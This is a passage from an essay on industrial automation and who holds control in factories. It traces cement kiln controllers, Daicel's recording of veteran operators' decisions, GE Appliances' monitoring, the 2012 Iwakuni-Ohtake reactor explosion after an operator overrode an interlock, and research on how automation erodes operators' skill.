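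Those hours probably included some of the hardest work. Operators preheated a cold kiln, which could take 30 hours after a long repair, then started it and raised production. They usually switched on the controller only when the kiln reached 70 to 100 per cent of its normal load. Start-up carries a considerable risk of damage, and an operator who leaves the routine work to a computer gets less practice for it. In their patent, Ostergaard and Gadeberg tried to automate this stage too, with the program taking over at 30 to 35 per cent of normal load.

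Operators could also return to manual control during normal running. A broken coating would have been a good reason to do so, at least with the simple two-input controller, because it would have made the torque reading misleading. Jantzen leaves the operator to judge whether manual or automatic control will work better, and remarks that this "may create conflicts". The running-time figure could be one source of conflict. A supplier can use it to show how well the controller works, but it also reflects how often operators turn the controller off. General Electric's "tape time" put its lathe operators under pressure in the same way, although there is no evidence that cement companies punished anyone for a low figure.

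Jantzen advised project managers to involve the users at every stage and make sure they considered the system "a help and not a threat". This is sensible, but it concerns how operators feel about the controller and does not give them the right to change it.

### Zuboff's pulp mills

Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School studied the arrival of computers in pulp mills and other workplaces in the 1980s. Unlike the kiln systems, the mills' computers displayed and controlled the process without a model of the operators' judgement. Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes how operators had relied on tacit knowledge, which managers called the "art" of running the plant. After computerisation, operators who used to feel or smell the pulp sat in control rooms reading numbers, which some of them did not trust.

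In *Short-Circuiting New Technology*, a newspaper article from the same year, Zuboff distinguishes between automating, in which computers carry out tasks that people used to do, and "informating", in which they produce new information about the work. A robot that welds a car, for example, also records its welds. A company can use such records to help workers make better decisions, but only if managers share the information and give workers the training and authority to act on it.

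Many managers resisted. At one mill, operators worked with a computer system that tracked costs, and managers opposed making the operators responsible for it. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, quotes a worker who explained that managers needed something to show for themselves because they had less job security than the unionised operators. Zuboff argued that managers treated knowledge as zero-sum, believing they would lose status if workers knew more. She also blamed the way companies accounted for new technology, often justifying it only by the labour it replaced. She thought it unfair to blame individual managers, because companies still judged them by the standards of their old role.

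Her account rests on long observation at a few workplaces. Burton-Jones's team found that only 33 of 186 articles citing her book in leading information systems journals engaged with its ideas in any detail.

Cement companies mostly automated control of their kilns. F. L. Smidth designed its program to copy the operator's actions and send its changes straight to the kiln. *A comparison of expert system and human operator performance* (1990) describes five systems that offered advice instead, built from Peray and Waddell's rules and from observation of a working kiln. But controllers that adjusted the kiln directly sold well. Haspel (1992), in *ABB-LINKMAN CLASSIC CONTROLS CEMENT KILN LIKE AN EXPERT*, reports that LINKman, a rival rule-based system that began at the cement company Blue Circle, was running in 42 plants.

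There is no sign that kiln managers fought to keep information from operators, as managers did at Zuboff's mill. They may not have needed to, because a controller that acts alone can work without operators understanding more. In *High-level control in cement production* (2020), Schmidt and Geibel list it as a key advantage that operators need to see little more than an on/off switch. Both work for KIMA, a company that makes controllers for cement plants.

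### Back to fuzzy rules

The mathematical models that had failed in the 1960s and 1970s later returned in a new form. In 2001 the German company Powitec ran a kiln for more than 24 hours without human intervention, using a predictive model that adjusted itself as conditions changed. Larger suppliers soon sold similar controllers. But according to Schmidt and Geibel, many companies had gone back to fuzzy logic by 2020.

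Schmidt and Geibel explain that a kiln wears, its fuel and raw materials vary, and its sensors drift, so a model fitted to the kiln last month may not suit it today. Engineers can retrain the model, but doing so often enough is impractical. A fuzzy rule probably lasts longer because a cooling kiln still needs more heat when its bricks are worn, even if the ideal amount has changed. Schmidt and Geibel do not say how many companies switched back, and KIMA has an interest in the answer because it has supplied nearly 200 fuzzy systems.

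Predictive models remained useful as soft sensors, programs that estimate quantities that can't be measured quickly enough. International Cement Review's *Fuller and Imubit launch AI process control solution* reports that by February 2026 two suppliers were adding soft sensors for free lime and kiln oxygen to an established controller. This may improve control, because laboratory results arrive late, but it also makes the system harder for an operator to check. If the soft sensor overestimates free lime, even a sound rule will add fuel that the kiln does not need.

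Controllers sold in 2026 also differ in whether they change the settings themselves or leave that to operators. Visionaize (2026) describes a system at a South Asian plant that analyses more than 250 variables and recommends settings to the kiln operators. The company says that heat consumption fell from 820 to 740 kilocalories per kilogram, a much larger saving than at Durkee, but it does not separate the effect of the recommendations from other changes at the plant. A plant can also start with recommendations and later move to automatic control, as ENEOS Materials did with a distillation column.

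More than a third of the German company alcemy's cement customers let its software directly control the mills that grind clinker. In International Cement Review's *alcemy shifts AI strategy towards autonomous cement production*, chief executive Leopold Spenner says he expects people to clean the data, set the boundaries and supervise the system. People then still set the limits but no longer choose the settings within them.

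The right to change the model may not stay at the plant. International Cement Review's *AI and the cement industry*, which summarises a recent UN report, describes a shortage of people who understand process engineering, automation and data science together. Schmidt and Geibel report that when the cement companies Lafarge and Holcim merged, many of the plants that left the group had to switch off their expert systems, which had depended on support and regular visits from the group's specialists. KIMA supplied replacement systems for the ball mills at the German plants that the building materials company CRH had bought. For a typical mill, KIMA's staff spend no more than five days on site and do the rest of the work remotely.

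## Daicel's chemical plant and its 8.4 million recorded decisions

The Japanese chemical company Daicel took its rules from its own operators, whereas F. L. Smidth had taken its first kiln rules largely from a textbook. Daicel also tried to cover every routine decision in running a factory. It began in 1996 at its main plant, Aboshi, in the city of Himeji, which makes cellulose acetate, a material for cigarette filters and the films in liquid-crystal screens. By 2000 operators there had a computer system that showed them what to check, what might be wrong and what to do about it. The system was a learned model of expert judgement, but it only gave advice, and operators still took the action themselves.

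### Why Daicel turned to its operators

Daicel's annual report, *ダイセルレポート 2021* (2021), says that in the 1990s the company had to cut costs because of a strong yen and foreign competition, and that many of its experienced workers were about to retire. Their skill was hard to replace because chemicals change out of sight inside pipes and tanks, and operators had to work out what was happening from temperatures and pressures.

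In *ダイセル式生産革新* (2010), JMA Management Review's special feature on Daicel's method, Hirokazu Nishitani of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology says this control-room work takes more than ten years to master. He explains that companies had left the training to the shop floor, so most of the important know-how about an older plant existed only in its operators' heads.

Daicel had already merged some of its operations to save money. *SDGs を支える生産革新の取り組み* (Miyoshi, 2022), a conference paper from inside the company, reports that these mergers relied on the operators' skill and increased their workload. Doing the same with less experienced people would have put safe operation at risk.

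Yoshimi Ogawa, a process engineer who later became Daicel's president, originated the method. He told JMA Management Review that much of a company's technology exists in its people, and that everyone should be able to use it. The magazine's publisher, the Japan Management Association, was promoting the method with Daicel, so the article is a friendly account.

### The four stages

The method starts with a survey by middle managers. Once a month, for a little over six months, they leave their departments and study the whole factory together. They examine the operators' workload during normal running and at other times, who decides what, and what waste costs the company. Ogawa wanted these managers, not consultants, to write the master plan. At Aboshi, the company's long-term plan had already set the main target of doubling productivity.

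In the second stage, the factory makes its operations more stable and its terminology more uniform. Departments that have long worked separately may use different names for the same equipment and different symbols on their drawings. Ogawa gave managers two weeks to agree on common piping diagrams, and most protested that it was impossible. Engineers also ask operators about the small faults they deal with every day, and remove as many as they can. They measure control-room workload by counting alarms and keystrokes.

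Stabilizing the plant has to come before any interviews about expertise. Miyoshi explains that operators on an unstable plant mostly describe how they dealt with past trouble, so the interviewers don't learn what the operators do to prevent it.

The third stage is to collect the operators' decisions and agree on one standard way of making each. In the fourth stage, the company puts these standards into software and reorganises the control rooms around it. Aboshi moved its operators into a single centre near the middle of the site. Ogawa warned that this must not become just a computer project, and Nishitani repeats a saying that the method is 20 per cent technique and 80 per cent a change in how people think.

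### Taking a veteran through the operability study

For the third stage, Daicel adapted a safety technique called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A HAZOP team goes through a plant piece by piece and asks what could make each flow, temperature or pressure depart from its intended value, and what would happen if it did. Daicel extended the method from hazards to everything an operator has to judge.

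In each interview, a facilitator asks the questions and a scribe writes down the answers. They take a veteran operator through three steps, monitoring, judging and acting, separately for safety, stability, quality and cost. At Mitsui Chemicals, which adopted the method in the 2000s, facilitators and scribes had to earn a certificate first. Their training covered how to draw out know-how according to set rules, put it into clear sentences and communicate with the operator.

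An invented example shows what one decision flow might contain. A reactor should run at 80 °C. The facilitator begins with stability and asks what the operator watches. The operator replies that 81 °C is nothing to worry about, but that 82 °C and still rising needs attention. The facilitator then asks what could cause the rise, how the operator tells the causes apart, and what to do in each case. The scribe ends up with something like this:

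| What the operator finds | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The flow of cooling water has dropped | A blocked filter at the pump | Switch to the standby pump |
| The feed is running faster than its setting | A faulty feed valve | Close a second valve until the feed is back to normal |
| A second thermometer still shows 80 °C | A faulty first thermometer | Go by the second one and call a technician |

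The facilitator then returns to the same temperature under the other headings. For quality, the operator might send anything made above 83 °C to a separate tank for testing. For safety, the operator would stop the feed altogether at 90 °C. For cost, the operator would avoid running both pumps longer than necessary. These answers can conflict, since a cautious operator would test more of the product than a thrifty one. When the company approves a standard, it settles that conflict for every shift.

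Engineers check the veterans' answers before they go into the system. Miyoshi points out that a few dozen kinds of equipment, such as pumps and heat exchangers, make up most of a chemical plant. Daicel wrote a checklist for each kind, based on engineering principles, and used it to test what the veterans had said. The finished standards include actions and the reasons for them. This check can remove a veteran's pointless habits, but engineers may also reject a sound habit because neither they nor the veteran can explain it.

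The study can also miss signs that operators notice without instruments. Nishitani describes its aim as covering every state of the plant that one can infer from sensors and alarms. An operator who reacts to a smell or a rattle could mention it in the interview, but the questions do not start from such signs, and the finished system could not detect them.

### How many decisions?

Daicel reports about 8.4 million decision flows. Miyoshi writes of "several million" case studies across the factory, while Ogawa said in 2010 that there were nearly 10 million for normal running alone. The database may have changed size between counts, and the three figures may refer to different things.

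None of these figures can be the number of questions that veterans answered one by one. Daicel spent about four years on the work, which is 480,000 minutes at 250 eight-hour days a year, so a single team would have had to record more than 17 decisions a minute. Even 20 teams working full time would each have had to record nearly one a minute. Daicel probably counted combinations of conditions, or reused the same flow for similar pieces of equipment. For example, if the reactor's temperature can be too high or too low, and each case has three possible causes and four headings, that one reading produces 24 flows. The total is therefore a better guide to the detail in the database than to how much the veterans knew.

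### The results that Daicel reports

Miyoshi reports that output per worker tripled, production costs fell by 20 per cent and each operator could watch two to three times as much plant. Daicel adds that Aboshi needed 60 per cent fewer people. The staff and productivity figures are consistent if output rose by about a fifth, because 40 per cent of the staff working at three times the old rate would produce 1.2 times as much.

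These figures all come from the company and cover the whole programme. Aboshi removed faults, redrew its diagrams, merged its control rooms and reorganised its jobs in the same few years. The second stage, which came before anyone recorded decision flows, would probably have produced some of the savings on its own. Ogawa stressed how much waste the factory could remove by reducing minor trouble, which costs money in scrapped product and extra labour as well as repairs.

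### From personal skill to company property

According to Miyoshi, Daicel turned the veterans' methods, which had depended on particular people, into technology and then into the company's intellectual property. It built those methods into a system designed to prevent the factory from returning to its old ways. The company also uses the standards to train new operators and design new processes, so a veteran's answers can go on shaping work in plants where the veteran never worked.

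A fixed standard limits managers as well as operators. Ikeura, an executive at Mitsubishi Chemical, recalled an operator telling him that site directors were just passers-by who would be gone in a few years. Each new director had brought new ideas and jargon, and the operators had to adapt. Mitsubishi Chemical had built its own database of know-how, but Ogawa told Ikeura that it covered only what interested Ikeura and that the next person in charge would change it. Operators who are tired of adapting to each new director may well welcome a standard that stays in place when the director leaves.

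The operators still give something up by sharing what they know, because the company then depends less on each of them. Before the study, Daicel could not run Aboshi well without people who knew what 82 °C meant. Afterwards it had their answers on file. This helped Daicel decide to cut the workforce by more than half, although the merged control rooms and the reduction in faults also contributed.

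Ogawa did not think the system should make every decision. People make more decisions than the 10 million on file, he said, so a company must keep asking which ones to standardise and which to leave to people's discretion. Daicel denies that it wanted to make people move like machines, and says standard procedures free them for more creative work. Neither statement specifies which decisions operators have a right to make. If the company alone decides this, it can later change which decisions it leaves to them.

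In theory operators can still add to the standard. Ogawa explained that Aboshi compares the several thousand actions they take each day with the decisions already in the system. In about ten years this had produced only around 100 new ones. The original study may have been remarkably thorough, or operators who work from a standard may mostly do what it recommends and so rarely discover anything new. The low figure fits both explanations, which have very different implications for what the next generation will know. An unsigned company history, *Establishing the Daicel production system and rolling it out group-wide (2008)*, suggests that the screen could itself become a new kind of tacit knowledge, used by people who no longer know what lies behind it.

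### The veterans at Mitsui Chemicals

Mitsui Chemicals brought the method to its Iwakuni-Ohtake plant, which later had a serious explosion, in 2012. Sixty per cent of the plant's employees were in their fifties, and the generation that had built up its know-how would have left by 2016. Managers visited Aboshi in August 2004 and launched their own programme in February 2006.

Finding out what operators dealt with from day to day took more than a year. The plant already investigated costly breakdowns, but operators had been handling most small upsets without managers or engineers hearing about them. That gave the operators real authority over these problems. The programme brought the upsets to light, which made them easier to fix and gave managers a say in how to handle them.

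The plant began standardising its operations in July 2007. Yamaguchi, the plant manager, told JMA Management Review that the veterans were more cooperative than he had expected. He said they had little reason to feel bad, since their own know-how was becoming the plant's standard. In October 2008 operators in the Ohtake part of the site started using the new control system. It had 200 screens instead of 300 and showed the information for tracing an alarm's cause on a single screen.

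Yamaguchi compared it to satellite navigation for a driver who is lost. Younger operators liked it because they could learn from it. Veterans also used it but did not feel quite the same way, and he remarked that some drivers ignore their navigation system. He said the real resistance to the method might come from its users, himself included. He thought human error was falling but had no figures.

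This is a manager's view of the veterans, and the article doesn't include their own accounts, but it is plausible. General Electric's machinists had reason to guard their skills because they expected to go on selling them for years. Operators close to retirement have little bargaining power left to protect and may enjoy being asked what they know. Younger operators lose more, because they may never have know-how that their employer lacks.

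### The Autonomous Production System

Daicel's first system could not use all the knowledge collected from the veterans. According to Daicel, computers at the time could not handle the calculations needed to find the best balance of quality, cost and energy. In 2020 the company announced the Autonomous Production System, which adds two artificial intelligence programs developed with the University of Tokyo. One looks for early signs of trouble in the process or equipment and traces the cause. The other predicts safety, quality, output and cost in real time and calculates the best operating conditions.

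Despite its name, the system assists operators rather than replacing them, according to Daicel. It shows them what is going wrong and what they could do about it. Daicel says this lets operators respond before a problem grows into one that a manager would have decided how to handle. Some decisions therefore move from managers to the control room. But the system proposes only the actions it classes as necessary for the plant's aims, so operators choose from a list that the software has already shortened, and whoever sets those aims influences what every list contains.

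The new programs also reduce the work of drawing out know-how, which Daicel calls the heart of the original method. This should make the method cheaper for other companies to adopt, but it may also mean fewer long conversations in which veterans can object to an engineer's interpretation of their answers.

Miyoshi reports that Daicel began installing the system at Aboshi in 2021, and that operators there were moving from dealing with trouble to the lighter work of preventing it. The company estimated that it could save up to 10 billion yen in production costs if it introduced the system at every suitable plant in Japan. The wider introduction has been slow, and in mid-2026 Daicel's website still described it as something the company would do. Daicel's *有価証券報告書* (2026), its annual filing for investors, sets out a strategy to 2030 that extends the original production method to newer businesses.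 The strategy also includes using AI in every area of work, mainly to support a reorganisation that delegates more authority.

### Which level of the firm gains?

One way to think about this question is the economist Luis Garicano's model in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In it, production constantly creates problems, some common and some rare. Teaching everyone to solve all of them would be wasteful, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest up to specialists. The specialists pass the rarest further up, so managers deal only with the exceptions.

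In a version with two levels, where each operator meets one problem per hour, the number of operators that one specialist can support is

$$n=\frac{1}{h(1-s)}$$

Here $s$ is the share of problems that operators solve themselves, and $h$ is the number of hours the specialist spends on each remaining problem. If operators solve 80 per cent and the specialist needs 15 minutes for each of the rest, then $n$ = 1/(0.25 × 0.2) = 20.

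A company can raise the number of operators each specialist can support in two ways. One is to make knowledge easier to obtain, which moves decisions down the hierarchy. With a database of answers, operators might solve 90 per cent of their problems, so that one specialist could support 40 of them. The other is to make communication easier, which moves decisions up the hierarchy because it gives the company a reason to train its operators less. A better way to send questions and readings to the specialist might halve the time for each problem to 7.5 minutes, which would also raise the number to 40. If the operators then solved only 70 per cent of their problems, the specialist could still support about 27 of them, more than at the start.

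Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen tested this prediction on American and European manufacturers in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014). They found that plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that combines a company's data on orders, stocks and costs. Production workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy where firms had internal data networks, which make communication easier.

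Firms that trust their workers might buy different software, so Bloom and colleagues also looked for differences in adoption unrelated to trust. For resource planning software, they used a firm's distance from the headquarters in Germany of SAP, the company that pioneered it, and the results became stronger. But the study covers an earlier generation of technology, and none of these programs recommended actions based on what a veteran would have done.

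Aboshi fits the first half of Garicano's prediction quite well. The system gave operators easy access to answers, and each could then monitor more of the plant. Miyoshi also notes that companies merging control rooms usually prepare operators to run a wider range of equipment but forget to prepare them for higher-level decisions, whereas Daicel meant to do both.

In Garicano's model, a worker who can solve a problem also decides what to do, which fits Daicel's plant less well. An operator who follows a decision flow does not need to ask a supervisor, but has not worked out the answer either. The operators who kept their jobs seem to have gained independence from the managers just above them, while the engineers who write and approve the standards gained influence over both groups. Middle managers probably did better than the model suggests, since they drew up the master plan and led the changes.

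Daicel has also bought technology that sends information to supervisors and managers. Hitachi's *Image Analysis System Using Cameras to Detect Deviations in Worker Activities* describes a system for Daicel's production of airbag inflators, the devices that fill an airbag with gas. The system uses cameras to track the positions of workers' hands, elbows and shoulders, compares them with a standard model of the task, and raises an alert if someone departs from it. Daicel's veterans provided data for the system by demonstrating the work on a mock-up of the production line in Hitachi's laboratory. Supervisors had previously inspected the work by eye at certain points, whereas the cameras cover all of it. Hitachi's *Taking Full Advantage of 4M Data in Manufacturing Workplaces* (2017) announced a dashboard that shows executives, plant managers and line supervisors what is happening on the shop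 floor. The veterans' know-how helps operators make decisions in the control room at Aboshi, but on the inflator line it helps the company check whether workers have followed the standard.

### GE Appliances in 2026

GE Appliances, which the Chinese company Haier bought in 2016, has gone further in sending information to the top. Its system differs from Daicel's because its cameras look for faulty products and do not reproduce a worker's judgement. NPR's *It can outthink me* describes the company's oven and cooktop factory in LaFayette, Georgia. If a camera there spots the wrong gasket on an oven, the system stops that part of the line without anyone's approval and plays loud rock music until someone comes. A stopped line costs between $300 and $500 a minute.

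Bill Good, the vice president of manufacturing, can see from headquarters in Kentucky how each of the company's nine major plants is running, down to the individual workstation. He can tell which machines have stopped, which parts are going to scrap and how much that costs. He told NPR that he used to phone plant managers to ask how they were doing, and now he asks why they are doing so badly.

Plant managers also receive a daily AI-written report on where the problems are and how to solve them. This ought to make them more independent, as resource planning software did in the firms that Bloom and colleagues studied. But headquarters sees the same problems, and a manager who ignores a recommendation may have to defend that choice on the phone, so plant managers could end up more or less independent. Good's position looks stronger, since he no longer relies on plant managers to tell him what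 has gone wrong.

Good also thinks AI has narrowed the gap between people like him, with nearly 40 years in manufacturing, and colleagues with five. Daicel wanted its decision flows to do the same. Good does not expect AI to replace large numbers of workers in the foreseeable future, and his company recently added 600 jobs in Georgia. But it also uses AI to decide where it needs fewer people, and moves the surplus workers to other tasks. Both people NPR quotes are managers, and neither explains whether an assembler who thinks the camera has made a mistake can restart the line.

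## The 2012 Iwakuni-Ohtake explosion and the operator's power to override

At 2:15 a.m. on 22 April 2012 a reactor exploded at Mitsui Chemicals' Iwakuni-Ohtake works in western Japan, killing one employee and injuring 25 people. The emergency system had shut the reactor down safely, but an operator then overrode it for reasons that made sense to him. The accident involved no learned model of expert judgement and is included as a contrast case, in which control passed from an automatic safety system back to a person.

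### From shutdown to explosion

The plant made resorcinol, an ingredient of tyre adhesives. In each batch, air bubbled through an oily liquid at 96 °C for about 40 hours and turned it into organic peroxides, which give off heat when they break down. The air also stirred the liquid. According to Mitsui Chemicals' *Resorcinol Plant Accident Investigation Committee Report* (2013), the cooling coils reached only the lower part of the tank, so they cooled the liquid above them only while it was being stirred.

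A fault in another part of the works cut off the steam supply. At 23:32, staff at the resorcinol plant pressed the emergency shutdown switch, 36 hours into a batch. An interlock shut off the air, sent in nitrogen to keep the liquid moving, and switched the coils from circulating water to an emergency supply.

| Time | In the reactor | What the operator did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| 23:52 | The temperature was not falling | He found the emergency water pressure low and had it raised |
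| 23:56 | The liquid near the coils peaked at 97.7 °C and began to cool | He thought it was cooling too slowly |
| 0:40 | Circulating water returned, but the nitrogen and the stirring stopped | He released the interlock in order to change the water |
| 0:44 onward | The lower liquid cooled while the upper liquid heated up | He watched the lower reading |
| 1:33 | The upper liquid reached 104 °C and set off an alarm | He took this for the temperature of the gas and added water from the top |
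| 1:45 | The upper liquid was still heating | He realised that the nitrogen was off, then checked the oxygen and pressure, which looked normal |
| 2:11 | The pressure was rising | He started the air compressor to restore stirring, then opened a relief valve by hand |
| 2:15 | The reactor burst | |

The committee estimated that the pressure reached at least 8 megapascals, ten times what the reactor was designed for. Debris started fires at a neighbouring plant, and damage was reported to 999 nearby buildings.

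### Why releasing the interlock seemed reasonable

The temperature reading near the coils fell by 1.6 °C in the 44 minutes before the interlock was released. At that rate, the reactor would have taken over seven more hours to reach 80 °C, the temperature the company later chose as safe for releasing the interlock.

Japan's National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health ran its own investigation and also thought the cooling was poor. Its report, *Chemical plant explosion caused by runaway reaction after stirring was suspended*, notes that the emergency nitrogen flowed at less than half the rate of the air that normally stirred the tank. The temperature had also fallen slowly after an earlier emergency shutdown. The operator was therefore right that the reactor was cooling too slowly, but wrong about the remedy.

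The operator chose circulating water because it had worked at the end of ordinary batches. But in an ordinary stop, air also helps cool the reactor, and this time there was none. A model trained to copy operators' actions from a log of ordinary batches could make the same mistake.

The control screen made the mistake hard to see. It showed temperatures as numbers without a trend and did not show the nitrogen flow. There was also no alarm for a loss of stirring. After the operator released the interlock, the reading near the coils kept falling as he had hoped, which seemed to confirm his decision. The only thermometer that could trigger the interlock was also in the lower part of the tank, so the interlock could not detect a hot upper layer either, but it would have kept the nitrogen flowing if he had left it on.

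The operator wanted to change only the water, but the release also stopped the nitrogen, and with it the stirring. Mitsui Chemicals' committee found that he knew a release would do this but did not notice it at the time. Neither the manual nor the training material mentioned this effect.

He also lacked the formal authority to release the interlock. *最近の重大事故に共通する要因* (High Pressure Gas Safety Institute of Japan, 2013) records that he did so without a superior's approval. But the manual did not define the "stable conditions" required before release, and the company had never made clear what the shift's chief should do in an emergency shutdown. Because the interlock was easy to release, whoever was at the controls had authority over it in practice.

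### Knowing why a procedure exists

The committee, four outside specialists whom the company appointed, named five underlying causes. Three concerned the works' safety systems: weak risk assessment, failure to pass on skills, and disregard for rules. The other two were a decline in on-site safety management and staff's weak sense of ownership of safety.

The committee's concern about "passing on skills" was mainly that the designers of the emergency shutdown had not conveyed their reasoning to the people who used it, rather than that veterans had not taught novices. Interviews with veteran operators, on which the Daicel method relies, would not have recovered that reasoning if the veterans had never heard it.

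Some of the knowledge may not have existed at the works. Earlier tests had led people to assume that the peroxide's temperature would shoot up only at 150 °C or more. In such tests, a technician heats a tiny sample quickly and watches for a burst of heat. In a large tank of still liquid, the heat cannot escape, so it speeds up the reaction that produces it. When JNIOSH insulated a sample to imitate this, the peroxide began heating itself at 95 °C, one degree below the reactor's normal operating temperature. Only stirring kept an ordinary batch from becoming a runaway reaction, and the operators had not been told at what temperature the danger began.

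Managers had also changed the process. In March 2011 they raised the raw material in each batch from 101 to 121 tonnes. According to the High Pressure Gas Safety Institute, a section manager could approve such changes, and nobody assessed their risks in an emergency shutdown. The operator did not create those risks, but people often blame an accident on whoever last used the controls.

The Institute compared this accident with two other fatal explosions at Japanese chemical plants within ten months. All three followed a shutdown. The Institute thought that training had not adapted to a generation of workers who had known only long, uninterrupted runs, and that companies passed on their successes but not their failures. It also found that workers were taught too little "know-why", the reasons behind a procedure. After a fourth explosion, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare and three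 other government bodies reported in 2014 that retirements and automation had left fewer people with experience of trouble.

That diagnosis is a plausible judgement about the industry, but none of these bodies measured operators' skill, and the committee did not find that this operator was out of practice.

### Had the Daicel method reached the plant?

The new control system that Mitsui Chemicals built with the Daicel method had probably not reached the resorcinol plant. The company introduced it first in the Ohtake area of the works, and the resorcinol plant was in the Iwakuni area. In October 2010, JMA Management Review reported that Iwakuni still had no integrated control room because the company had cut investment after two years of losses. There is no public sign that the company built one in the 18 months before the explosion.

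The plant may have used the earlier stages of the method, since every section manager at the works took part when the programme began in 2006. The accident reports do not mention the method, either as a cause or as something that could have helped, so the explosion is not evidence for or against recording veterans' decisions.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Three decades earlier, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had explained why people so often struggle when an automatic system hands over control. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. The better the system works, the less practice operators get at taking over. Yet taking over demands more skill than routine control, because by then something has usually gone wrong.

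According to Bainbridge, operators who only watch a process lose their sense of how far and when to move a control, so even a veteran may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. They also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and they lose track of the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

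Monitoring the process is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Only part of this description fits the Iwakuni operator. He had been working on the reactor for an hour before the release and had plenty of practice at cooling it, though under different conditions. Two of Bainbridge's other points fit him better: a display that is ideal for normal running can hide an abnormal state, and knowledge that people never use may fail to come to mind. The second could explain why he knew about the nitrogen but did not think of it.

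JNIOSH and Bainbridge differ on how much an operator should improvise. JNIOSH advises workers never to invent emergency procedures on the spot. It also wants companies to define when a shutdown has failed and what to do next, which would have given the operator a procedure to follow. Bainbridge doubts that written procedures can cover everything, and finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. For a reactor full of peroxide, JNIOSH's rule is surely the safer default, but it works only for failures that somebody has foreseen, and nobody had foreseen the one at Iwakuni.

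*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's argument from automation to training, procedures and design, which can also add to the problems they are meant to solve. The committee endorsed 15 direct remedies of these kinds. Eight changed equipment, alarms or screens, and seven changed manuals, training or risk reviews. The most dependable is probably the change that keeps the nitrogen flowing after a release, because nobody has to remember to do it.

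A new checklist also requires the chief to confirm that the liquid is at 80 °C or below and oxygen is at 1 per cent or less before anyone releases the interlock. This moves the right to override up one level. A chief may have no more practice at emergencies than the operator, as Bainbridge warned of supervisors in general, but can at least check the temperature and oxygen readings.

Operators sometimes override automation to keep their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought that skill gave operators confidence and status, and that a job reduced to monitoring was very boring but carried great responsibility.

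Her argument also applies to learned models that give advice. She wrote that operators who follow a recommendation react more slowly than those who work out what to do themselves, and get no practice in thinking. If operators are supposed to check the computer's decisions, the computer has to decide in a way and at a speed they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient.

### What experiments have measured

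Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Participants chose routes in a simulated driving task, either unaided or with an expert system at one of four levels of automation, which roughly match advice, approval, action with a veto and unattended action. The expert system then failed, and everyone had to choose alone. People who had used full automation took longer over their first decisions after the failure than those who had worked unaided. They had noticed the facts about as well but understood them less well. People at the middle levels were less affected. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of understanding to the shift from making decisions to monitoring them. A laboratory session is too short for skills to fade, so the experiment shows a loss of understanding during the task rather than deskilling.

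Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had studied complacency two years earlier. Their participants did two tasks by hand while an automatic system watched engine gauges for faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Those whose system had constant reliability missed far more of the faults it failed to catch. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the faults efficiently. Complacency in this experiment was partly a way of coping with too much to do, which matters where a company gives each operator more of the plant to watch, as Daicel did.

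In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it also made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when a system went from helping people interpret information to helping them choose an action. If the same is true in factories, a screen that explains why a temperature is rising carries less risk than one that also recommends what to do.

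Professionals who know a plant well may be able to use more automation without becoming less able to understand and control it. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for this trade-off in 2020 among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Most of the laboratory evidence for the trade-off comes from simpler tasks that people had only just learned.

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still steer and scan their instruments well. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. What went wrong at Iwakuni was closer to these difficulties than to a loss of manual skill.

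The other study comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. A factory could hardly repeat the study for emergencies, because an operator may go years without one.

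### Who will supervise the plant later

Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models one way this could happen. In the model, a novice can acquire tacit knowledge only by working alongside an expert, and provides labour in exchange. If a machine does the novice's share of the work, the expert has less reason to take on a novice.

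A plant with ten expert operators might once have needed ten juniors to take samples and log readings. If software does the logging and the plant needs only six juniors, at most six people will be ready when the ten experts retire. The plant saves four wages immediately, but the shortage appears years later. Ide finds that firms automate too much early-career work because they do not bear the full loss when later generations are less skilled. By a rough calculation, this could lower annual growth in US output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points.

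Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo argued in 2025 that AI reduces the value of the simple work apprentices do in exchange for training, but can also raise the value of the expertise they are working towards. In their account, apprenticeship survives if the second effect is strong enough. In a factory, that may depend on whether the company still wants experts who can overrule the software or only people to watch it.

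Both models assume that experts have skills to show novices. Bainbridge's problem can arise even when every novice has a mentor, because at a plant that never shuts down, a junior could sit beside a veteran for ten years and learn nothing about shutdowns. The remedy then is practice rather than more entry-level jobs.

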